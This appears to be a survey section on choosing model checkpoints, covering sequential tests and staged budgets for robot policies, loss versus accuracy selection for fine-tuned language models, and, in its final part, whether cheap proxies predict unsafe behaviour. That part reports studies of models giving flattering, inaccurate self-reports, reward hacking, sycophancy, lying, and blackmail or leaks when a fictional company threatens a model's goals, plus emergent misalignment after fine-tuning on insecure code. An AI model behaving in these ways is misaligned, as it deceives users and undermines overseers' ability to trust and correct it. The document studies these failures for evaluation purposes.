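Snyder and colleagues tried STEP on two checkpoints from one training run of a towel-folding policy, saved after 10,000 and 80,000 steps. Over 50 rollouts each, the checkpoints succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. STEP would have stopped after 19 rollouts of each checkpoint with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so the larger maximum would have added only four rollouts per checkpoint.

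Close comparisons still require many trials. On the task of putting a carrot on a plate, Octo succeeded in 68% of 100 rollouts and OpenVLA in 76% of 100, and STEP could not separate them. If those were the true rates, even an idealised test designed using them would need about 500 rollouts of each model for an 80% chance of reaching a decision.

STEP needs software, which its developers have released, but a cruder sequential test can be done by hand. The evaluator runs the current favourite and a challenger from the same starting conditions and ignores every scene where both succeed or both fail. The score starts at 1. The evaluator multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the challenger succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the favourite does, and chooses the challenger if the score reaches 20. If the challenger is no better, the score does not tend to rise, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at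 most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. Nine wins and one loss give 19.2, so testing continues, and a tenth win gives 28.8, which is enough to choose the challenger. Tests built on this principle have no fixed maximum number of trials. Snyder and colleagues found that a more refined version needed more trials than STEP in many close comparisons.

Both tests consider only whether each rollout succeeds or fails. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to more detailed measures, which can tell policies apart sooner when most rollouts fail but some get further than others.

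### Dividing trials among several candidates

When there are more than two checkpoints, testing them all equally wastes trials on clearly bad ones. Statisticians call the problem of finding the best option with few trials best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Successive halving, one simple method, divides the trials equally between rounds, tests every remaining candidate equally often in each round, and then drops the worse half. With eight candidates and 120 rollouts, each candidate gets five in the first round, the best four get ten more, and the best two get another 20. The last two end up with 35 rollouts each, compared with 15 under an equal split.

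A good candidate is most at risk of elimination in the early rounds. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 80% has a 6% chance of succeeding no more than twice in five rollouts, which could eliminate it. Elimination is most likely when several other candidates are nearly as good, and losing the checkpoint then reduces the final choice's success rate the least.

Ranking every candidate is much harder than finding a good one. Forty checkpoints form 780 pairs, and the simplest way to keep the overall error rate to 5% is to divide that 5% among them. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by passing each decided comparison's share straight to those still undecided. The method then tends to run policies from the comparisons with the largest shares, and it can give a partial ranking whenever the evaluator stops. On recorded results for four real-robot policies, it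 needed about half as many trials as the simple division.

In tests on synthetic data with up to 500 trials per policy, ranking five policies took 1,102 trials in total and identified the better policy in nine of the ten pairs. Ranking twenty policies took 9,075 trials. A laboratory with 200 rollouts should therefore aim to find one good checkpoint without trying to rank the others.

AnyRank can also use earlier information, such as scores from a simulator or a learned world model, to decide how to divide trials and error allowance. Because the information affects nothing else, bad information cannot raise the error rate. Good information may not save many trials. On a towel-folding task, a world model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the real results but reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195. Using an offline score to exclude weak checkpoints before any robot trials would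 probably save more, but it removes the protection against bad information, because a good checkpoint that the score ranked badly would never be tested.

### A worked budget of 200 rollouts

These methods fit together in a procedure for choosing among 40 checkpoints:

| Stage | Checkpoints | Rollouts of each | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard broken checkpoints offline | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortlist offline | up to 40 | 0 | 0 |
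| First round on the robot | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Second round | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Final round | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Confirm the winner | 1 | 80 | 80 |

The first stage removes checkpoints with obvious faults, such as predicted actions outside the robot's limits, no movement in the opening frames, or an error many times larger than the other checkpoints'. Passing this stage is weak evidence that a checkpoint will work. Jia's compressed policy matched the original almost exactly on two offline measures over 600 recorded runs, but it failed in all 72 simulated trials, while the original succeeded in 40. The difference was clear after the first 24 trials.

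The laboratory could shortlist the six checkpoints with the best offline scores, the last one saved, and one drawn at random from the others. The last two guard against a score that ranks worse checkpoints higher, as validation loss did on Can Sort. If a score is known to suit the type of policy, a shorter list may be enough, such as RACE's top five in the simulated runs of Kim and colleagues. A shortlist based on simulator results needs similar care. The TRI LBM Team found that the best checkpoint generally came earlier in training for simulated tasks than for real ones, and fine-tuned for 10,000 steps for simulated tasks and 30,000 for real ones.

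In the three robot rounds, every remaining candidate should face the same starting conditions. Suppose the two finalists end with 28 and 25 successes in 35 trials each. This gap is far too small to prove that the first is better, but the laboratory has to keep one of them, and the first is more likely to be better.

The last 80 rollouts use new starting conditions from the range the robot will encounter in use. If the winner succeeds in 60, the laboratory reports 75%, with an interval of 65% to 83%, rather than the 80% from the selection rounds. If the laboratory finds that rate too low and switches to the runner-up, it has made another selection and needs another set of fresh trials. A laboratory that needs only the best available checkpoint, not a precise success rate, could move some of the 80 rollouts to the earlier rounds.

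*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of small learned corrections to a robot policy's actions, used a similar staged search on a larger scale, with 181 checkpoints and four tasks. Testing every checkpoint on 100 scenarios per task would have taken 72,400 trials. Instead, the researchers screened the checkpoints on some of the scenarios and tested only six finalists on all of them. The whole search took 7,980 trials, or 11% of the full number. The winner succeeded in only three more of the 400 scenarios than a later checkpoint, so the choice between those two could easily have been luck. The study reports the scores it used for selection, without a separate confirmation.

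### Keeping the comparison fair

No statistical method can correct for conditions that favour one checkpoint. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting arrangements. When they retested it after someone had reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight rollouts. If its success rate had not changed, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 times. If they had tested one checkpoint before the reorganisation and another after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the room for a difference between the checkpoints.

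Laboratories usually protect against gradual changes in lighting, wear or the operator's attention by running all the candidates from one starting condition, in random order, before setting up the next. The changes then affect every candidate about equally. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes such a protocol for two-armed robots. Successive halving works with this protocol as long as the laboratory compares candidates within a round. Retesting one of the first round's checkpoints in each later session would also help to reveal a change in conditions.

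An operator who knows which policy is running can bias the comparison. Someone who hopes the newest checkpoint will win may place the object a little more conveniently when resetting the scene, or give a struggling robot a few more seconds. The TRI LBM Team hid the policy's identity from the operators, who matched each scene to a transparent image of the intended arrangement. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend that the tests be run by people who didn't record the demonstrations, because those who did know which set-ups make the task easy.

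Evaluators also need to define success before the trials begin. Three of the same researchers once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, then hesitate and tip over the cup while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. The time limit can matter just as much. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, compared eight models under two limits, one three times as long as the other. The order changed in 12 of the 28 possible pairs, so an evaluator who picks the limit after seeing the results can often decide which model ranks higher.

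A single success rate can also combine failures with very different consequences. In another of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' tests, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 rollouts, which is no real difference. The first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. On a pancake-flipping task, the policy with the lowest success rate, 4 of 23 rollouts, never collided with anything, while another succeeded in 11 of 17 but collided in two. Someone choosing a checkpoint to work near people would want those collisions counted separately.

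## Choosing checkpoints of fine-tuned language models

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is imitation learning with text. A developer takes a model pretrained on a huge body of general text and trains it to give a high probability to reference answers for a set of prompts. To choose among the saved checkpoints, the developer can compute each one's loss on held-out answers or grade the answers it generates. The two methods often disagree, as they do on robots, but the consequences have been much smaller in the studies so far.

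### How token-level loss scores an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To compute the validation loss, a program feeds it the prompt and the reference answer and calculates the same log loss as in behaviour cloning, averaged over tokens:

$$L(c) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p_c\big(y_{ij}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<j}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the checkpoint, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{ij}$ is token $j$ of its reference answer, $y_{i,<j}$ is the part of that answer before token $j$, and $M$ is the total number of reference tokens. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of $L$, which ranks checkpoints in the same order.

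This is an open-loop score, because the model always continues from the reference's words. Suppose the reference solution is "3 boxes of 4 pens make 12, and 12 plus 5 is 17", and the model assigns "14" a higher probability than "12". The loss rises at that token, but the program then supplies the correct "12", which makes the rest easy to predict. When the model writes the solution itself, "14" stays in the text, and adding 5 correctly gives 19. The loss can also underrate a model that would solve the problem correctly in different words, since it may assign low probability to many of the reference's tokens.

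Confidence matters to the loss in a way that it doesn't to the written answer. In this hypothetical example, each question has two possible one-token answers, and the model writes the more probable one:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, question 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Question 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Question 3 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Question 4 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
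| Average loss | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Correct answers | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The late checkpoint answers more questions correctly, but its loss is nearly twice as high because of one confident mistake. This can happen when a model sees the same training examples many times.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. In the supervised stage, the team trained the model for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. It began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but further training improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a network that learns from people's rankings of answers to score new ones. The team used this score to choose the final supervised model.

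The reward model is also a proxy, but it scores answers that the checkpoint generated. It predicted the preferences of the people whose rankings it was trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other people about 70% of the time. The 72% figure is close to the rate at which two of the project's trained labellers agreed with each other, about 73%.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They found no correlation between perplexity and the quality of the generated text. They trained for 15 epochs and used 50 held-out prompts to pick a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

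Both teams judged open-ended answers, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. Questions with one correct answer make it easier to measure how much worse the lowest-loss checkpoint performs than the best one.

### Seventy-five runs with checkable answers

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares selection rules on 75 training runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. Each was fine-tuned on roughly 2,700 examples of either maths problems or commonsense questions. In the median run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points in test accuracy.

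Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss gave an accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32 points lower). On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths problems, 0.76 points is about ten questions. Even when the researchers kept only about five checkpoints per run, the lowest-loss rule was 0.57 points worse.

They also tested two rules based on generated answers:

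- **Generated accuracy** keeps the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly.
- **Checkpoint agreement** needs no reference answers. For each question, it finds the answer that the largest number of checkpoints gave, then keeps the checkpoint that gives these common answers most often. If most checkpoints make the same mistake, this rule rewards it.

#### Three separate comparisons

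A claim that a selection rule "works" could mean that it improves with more validation data, that it beats the lowest-loss rule, or that it beats keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues measure each of these. If $A(r)$ is the test accuracy of the checkpoint that rule $r$ keeps, the three quantities are

$$D_r = A(r_{\text{full}}) - A(r_{32}), \qquad H_r = A(r) - A(\text{loss}), \qquad G_r = A(r) - A(\text{last})$$

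where $r_{32}$ uses 32 validation examples and $r_{\text{full}}$ uses all of them. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns use the full validation set.

| Runs | Rule | Gain from more data ($D_r$) | Gain over lowest loss ($H_r$) | Gain over last checkpoint ($G_r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 maths runs | Generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
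| | Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| | Lowest loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| 12 new commonsense runs | Generated accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| | Checkpoint agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| | Lowest loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

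Both generation-based rules beat the lowest-loss rule, but so does keeping the last checkpoint, and neither generation-based rule clearly beats that. In the maths runs, selecting by generated accuracy gave a score 0.01 points above the last checkpoint's, and selecting by lowest loss gave one 0.70 points below it. A paper that compared only these two rules could report the 0.71-point difference as an improvement, although a developer who had always kept the last checkpoint would gain almost nothing by switching to generated accuracy.

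The maths results come from a new analysis of existing runs. The commonsense runs are stronger evidence because the researchers fixed their plan before training and chose checkpoints before seeing the test results.

#### How much validation data helps

When checkpoints were chosen by generated accuracy on 32 maths questions, they were on average 0.31 points worse than the last checkpoint. This gap shrank steadily as questions were added and was gone at the full set of just over 300, because larger samples are less noisy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error is about eight points with 32 questions and 2.6 points with 305. Giving every checkpoint the same questions cancels some of this noise, but the real differences between checkpoints are often only a point or two.

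More maths examples barely helped the lowest-loss rule, just as a larger held-out set didn't rescue it in robomimic.

Chang and colleagues also tried 1,024 maths questions on 12 of the existing runs. Choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy then scored 0.35 points higher than using the last checkpoint, but the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34, so the rule may have a small advantage that the study couldn't detect. Results also varied between set-ups. With the full validation sets of the main maths analysis, the rule did better than the last checkpoint in nine combinations of model and task and worse in ten.

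The best-of-many bias seen in robot trials also appears here. The checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

### A model that searches before answering

A language model acts as a software agent when it can use tools and read the results. Its choices then determine part of its next input, as a robot's do. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained such agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each agent had up to five turns, enough for four searches and an answer. It learned from a much larger model's demonstrations, with one to four for each of 1,000 questions.

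In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, while the most accurate checkpoint came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. The researchers measured these drops on the same 3,000 questions they used to find the best checkpoint, which slightly exaggerates them.

The individual scores make the lowest-loss rule look even worse. The study lists 12 runs trained on full demonstrations (one apparently has no recorded loss curve), and the first-epoch checkpoint had the lowest accuracy in all of them. In the 10 runs where the rule selected that checkpoint, it therefore selected the worst one. Keeping the last checkpoint would have lost only 0.3 points on average and never more than 1.2. In the 12th run, an exception to the usual pattern, accuracy peaked after the second epoch, but by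 only a tenth of a point.

The same study trained agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The researchers saved 16 checkpoints over eight epochs in each of 15 runs and tested every checkpoint on 768 episodes. In every run, the best checkpoint came between the fifth and eighth epochs.

A poor selection rule could also have distorted the study's main comparison, which was between collecting more full demonstrations from the larger model and having it take over partway through the agent's own attempts. On HotpotQA, two-turn takeovers beat the best result from full demonstrations by 0.5 points. Loss-based selection would have lowered the score by more than that in each of the 11 runs, so applying it to only one of the methods could have changed which one scored higher.

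### Coverage and the tournament

Many developers let a model try a problem several times and use a checker, such as a set of software tests, to pick out a correct answer. This is called best-of-$N$ sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that its success depends on coverage, meaning whether the model gives good answers enough probability to turn up within $N$ tries. They measure failures of coverage by

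$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where $\pi_D(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in the process that generated the training data, and $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability for it. A lower value is better. Average loss can be misleading because a few answers with extremely low probabilities can dominate it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 needs an unusual answer that never appeared in training, and the model gives it zero probability. The average loss is infinite, but the model fails on only 0.1% of prompts.

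Answer length causes a similar problem. An average loss of 0.05 per token adds up to 20 over a 400-token answer, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion for that exact text. At that total, the log-loss guarantee for behaviour cloning provides almost no information about success. Much of the loss may come from harmless choices of wording. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of language models, training on more data can give good coverage almost regardless of answer length, even when the total loss per answer remains large.

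Nobody can compute $\text{Cov}_N$ directly for ordinary data because $\pi_D$ is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a tournament between checkpoints:

1. Compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each complete held-out answer.
2. For every pair of checkpoints, find the share of answers to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability.
3. Record each checkpoint's largest share against any rival.
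4. Keep the checkpoint for which this number is smallest.

Here is a hypothetical tournament with $N = 10$ and four prompts, each with one correct answer:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, prompts 1 to 3 | 0.90 each | 0.20 each |
| Prompt 4 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Average loss per answer | 1.23 | 1.61 |
| Share of answers where the rival gives 10 times the probability | 25% | 0% |
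| Expected success with one try | 68% | 20% |
| Expected success with ten tries | 77% | 89% |

Checkpoint A has the lower loss, but B wins the tournament. B is better for someone who can sample ten answers and check them, while A is much better for someone who will use the first answer. The tournament is therefore useful for repeated sampling, but not as a general replacement for loss. It also suits choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning, because that too needs the model to produce some good answers to learn from.

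Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a graph reasoning task. The models' fit to the data kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted best-of-$N$ success better than fit did when $N$ was large, and about equally well when $N$ was small. The tournament also selected better checkpoints for best-of-$N$ than the lowest-loss rule. Their proof covers other tasks under stated assumptions, but this experiment is small compared with the 75 runs of Chang and colleagues.

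### Eighty scores from one reading

Generating and marking answers from every checkpoint can take a lot of compute, so a better score that takes little compute would still be useful. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) calculate 80 scores when a model is run on expert solutions. Each solution takes a single forward pass, in which the network processes the text once without generating any.

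At each token of the solution, the program calculates ten statistics. They include the usual loss, whether the expert's token is among the model's top one, two, three or five choices, and how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It then averages each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

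Here $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. Suppose a solution ends "so the total is 17", and the model's top choice is right for the first four words but wrong for the number. Its unweighted accuracy is 80%. If each of the four words has weight 0.2 and the number has weight 1, its weighted accuracy is 44%. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter is similar to measuring a robot's action error only at the decisive moments of a task. Checking only the top choice also avoids the large penalty for a single confident mistake, which raised the late checkpoint's loss in the earlier example.

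Patel and colleagues used the scores to rank 18 models on six difficult tests of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used results from some of the models on four of the tests to learn how to combine the scores, then ranked all 18 models on the other two tests.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
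| One of the 80 scores | 0.54 |
| Three scores combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 scores combined | 0.81 |

The improvement from 0.36 to 0.81 is impressive, but it isn't a direct comparison with validation loss on the task, because the first baseline uses unrelated web text and the combined scores draw on some of the models' results on other tests. The second baseline did no better than web text, which shows that expert solutions aren't enough by themselves.

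The method also helped to choose training data. One score, computed with very small models, correctly ranked pairs drawn from 25 text collections more than 85% of the time, using about 1/100,000 of the computation needed to train the target model. In a third experiment, Patel and colleagues predicted a model's final accuracy on ten tests from the first 80,000 of 1.4 million training steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss.

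There is less evidence on checkpoint selection. Across post-training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, selected scores had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.84, averaged over five tests. Patel and colleagues left out a sixth test, on which the model hardly improved. If accuracy mostly rises during training, the step number alone would also correlate highly with it, and the last checkpoint would be a good choice. A stronger test would compare the accuracy of the checkpoint chosen using the scores with that of the last checkpoint. They also haven't tested the scores on agents, whose inputs soon differ from those in any expert's record.

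### Why the gaps are smaller than in robotics

Chang and colleagues found that the most accurate checkpoint was 0.97 points better than the last one on the full test set, so the lowest-loss checkpoint was about 1.7 points below the best. For the search agents, the median gap was 3.9 points. In robotics, the lowest-loss checkpoint was 22 points below the best on PushT and 78 points below on robomimic's Square task.

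However, loss isn't necessarily a better guide for text than for robot tasks. A regret of 1.7 points is roughly half of the typical 3.5-point range between the best and worst checkpoints. In Kim and colleagues' eight simulated robot tasks, choosing by validation loss sacrificed only about a quarter of the range. The language model checkpoints were more alike, so a bad choice mattered less.

Pretraining is a likely reason. A fine-tuned language model can already write and do some arithmetic before the first training step, while robomimic's policies learned their tasks from a few hundred demonstrations. Kim and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why loss was a better guide for π0.5 than for Diffusion Policy. Training length and schedule may matter too. Most of the runs by Chang and colleagues lasted about three epochs, while robomimic trained some of its policies for 2,000. The updates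 in Chang and colleagues' runs also became smaller towards the end, which tends to make late checkpoints similar.

The amount of feedback also differs. A robot makes hundreds of decisions in a rollout. The search agent had at most five turns, and if it wrote an invalid command, it received an error message and could try again. A maths model doesn't act on an outside environment, but it must continue from its own mistakes. The larger shortfall for search agents fits this explanation, but those agents also used a smaller model than most of the maths runs and learned from different data.

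One could separate these causes by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on agent tasks of increasing length. If feedback is the main cause, choosing checkpoints by loss should hurt performance more as the number of turns grows.

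## Whether cheap measurements predict unsafe behaviour

Choosing the wrong fine-tuned checkpoint often costs only a few points of accuracy. A checkpoint that deceives its user or attacks someone else's computer can do far more damage. Because behavioural safety evaluations are slow, it is tempting to use validation loss, a questionnaire or a multiple-choice test instead. The argument for this substitution has four premises:

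1. The quick measure rises and falls with the harmful behaviour.
2. It does so across the checkpoints that the developer is choosing between, which may be much more alike than models from different companies.
3. It does so in the conditions in which people will use the model.
4. It is accurate at the failure rates that matter, which may be far below one in a hundred.

The argument depends on all four, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, Cowling's action error tracked robot success across different amounts of training data but didn't usefully predict it among models trained on the same amount. A measure that sounds relevant to safety can also mislead, as the open-loop collision score did in Guo and colleagues' driving study, where it favoured checkpoints that drove worse in simulation.

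### Asking a model what it would do

Perhaps the quickest safety test is to ask the model how it would behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine behavioural evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- misuse of forbidden tools under growing pressure
- factual knowledge, as a comparison that doesn't involve values
- sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer when the user objects
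- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- forbidden actions by an airline service agent
- how often that agent hands the customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaks and letting someone die when a fictional company threatens the model's goals

The 12 model entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus three leading models, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each evaluation covered several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up correct answers in that subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. They chose the wording of the questions using one set of conditions and scored the predictions once, on a separate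 set fixed in advance.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, after seeing the items, about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | +0.35 |
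| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Models' self-reports barely predicted their behaviour when the models saw only a description. Seeing the exact items helped, but the models' answers were about as predictive when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. The answers also matched other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as the answering model's own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe a typical AI assistant, perhaps because they learned from text about such assistants.

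Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. In the test of misuse under pressure, their self-reports averaged 42 points below the measured rates. Some models predicted that they would never show the behaviour being tested. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, so its predictions could not be used for ranking.

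The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the trained model's predictions partly described the model before training. A developer who trained one checkpoint to report on itself couldn't assume that its reports would be accurate for the next one.

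These averages combine many correlations that are noisy because each used only 7 to 33 conditions. The researchers also had to exclude nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the model never misbehaved, because there was no variation to predict. Evaluators would most like help with these cases, where a model looks safe in testing but might still fail in use.

### Why other models can't reveal a bad checkpoint

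A correlation of +0.53 might make other models' average behaviour look like a promising substitute for testing. However, it measures how well the average predicts which situations are riskier for a given model, and choosing a checkpoint requires knowing which model is riskier. Let $y_{c,i}$ be the rate at which checkpoint $c$ misbehaves in situation $i$, and split it into two parts:

$$y_{c,i} = a_i + d_{c,i}$$

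Here $a_i$ is the other models' average rate in that situation, and $d_{c,i}$ is the checkpoint's departure from it. For two checkpoints, A and B, the difference is

$$y_{A,i} - y_{B,i} = d_{A,i} - d_{B,i}$$

The average cancels out. It gives every candidate the same prediction, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Suppose other models break a rule in 5%, 20% and 40% of runs in three situations, and a new checkpoint breaks it in 35%, 50% and 70%. The correlation between the two sets of rates is +1.00, yet the new checkpoint breaks the rule 30 percentage points more often in every situation. Whatever fine-tuning did to cause this increase is entirely in $d$, which only a measurement of the checkpoint itself can reveal.

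Blandfort and Pawar also estimate how much of the reliably measurable variation between situations is specific to one model. If $r$ is the correlation with other models' behaviour and $r_{\max}$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{r_{\max}}\right)^2$$

The figure was about 4% for factual knowledge and 10% for reward hacking, but 97% for the airline agent. For that agent's forbidden actions, the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of other models was −0.09. The average was therefore least useful for a long task with tools, where testing is also most expensive. It could still help evaluators decide which situations to test first.

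### Misconduct that appears during fine-tuning

Research on emergent misalignment shows how harmful behaviour can change between checkpoints of the same run. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad conduct causes bad conduct in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

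Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. At each checkpoint of the open models, they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and had it complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. The speaker ended the friendship in the completion from a model trained on secure code, but threatened the person with a gun in the completion from the same model trained on insecure code. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the scores with those of a model trained on secure code.

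Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one run. These are the seven affected runs, each about 40 training steps long:

| Model | Last step before detectable misalignment | Coding skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
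| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill before the misalignment appeared. The skill score therefore barely changed while the models' broader behaviour got worse, and its average correlation with the alignment score was only 0.07. Choosing the last checkpoint, which worked well for accuracy in the runs by Chang and colleagues, would have meant choosing a misaligned model in all seven cases.

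The results also support stopping early, but the developer has to find the right step by testing behaviour, because that step differed between models and even between two runs of Qwen3-235B. Testing with 720 completions per checkpoint could still miss a small change.

#### Whether loss showed the change

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, and compared the models' misalignment with their loss on the training data. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss fell, so choosing models by lowest loss would have favoured the most misaligned ones. Changing how the learning rate varied during training didn't produce a meaningfully safer model with the same or lower loss.

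In these experiments, lower loss tended to accompany more harmful behaviour, so the usual rule of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would tend to favour the more harmful ones. A developer would know to reverse the rule only if they knew that the data taught bad conduct, because with good training examples a falling loss normally means that the model is learning what it should. In some runs, the loss also fell quickly and then levelled off, so it was little help in distinguishing the later checkpoints.

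This relationship is closer than the one Schreiber and Goldstein found with coding skill. One possible reason is that a skill score can reach its maximum while the loss keeps falling, as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gives. The studies also used different models, data and tests, so this explanation is uncertain.

Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but it was not a reliable substitute for measuring general alignment either. Truthfulness got worse in 13 of the insecure-code runs and general alignment in seven, but only five runs showed both. Relying on TruthfulQA would have missed two of the seven misaligned runs and flagged eight others.

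The subject of the training data also mattered. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the sentence test, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This is partly because the test covers harm and safety, which the medical data directly concern.

#### Signals inside the network

Changes in a model's weights might reveal misalignment without the need to generate answers. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger, who compared the changes made by fine-tuning with a direction in weight space associated with misalignment. The comparison detected misalignment during training, but the evidence so far comes from models with about 7 billion weights.

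*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the size of training updates and the direction of weight changes, but shifts in these signals didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. It also found that differences in response length largely explained the misalignment it had measured. This casts doubt on some behavioural scores as well as the internal signals, because a proxy could match a score closely by tracking answer length.

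### How far safety benchmarks agree

Developers often run a standard set of safety prompts on each model, which takes much less effort than building long scenarios. If different sets ranked models in the same order, any one of them might be a reasonable measure of general safety. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared five such suites on 26 small language models, with 124 million to 4 billion weights:

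| Suite | What it tests | Prompts or format |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench 2024 | Risks named in regulations and company policies | 5,694 prompts, free text |
| SALAD-Bench | A broad range of unsafe behaviour | 21,318 prompts, free text |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 prompts, free text |
| Simple Safety Tests | Short and obviously unsafe requests | 100 prompts, free text |
| BBQ | Social bias | Multiple choice |

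The rankings varied substantially between suites. For example, Gemma 2-2B IT did well on HarmBench, AirBench and BBQ, but the Llama 3.2 Instruct models led on Simple Safety Tests. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the rankings aren't directly comparable, because a model near the top of one can be much lower on another.

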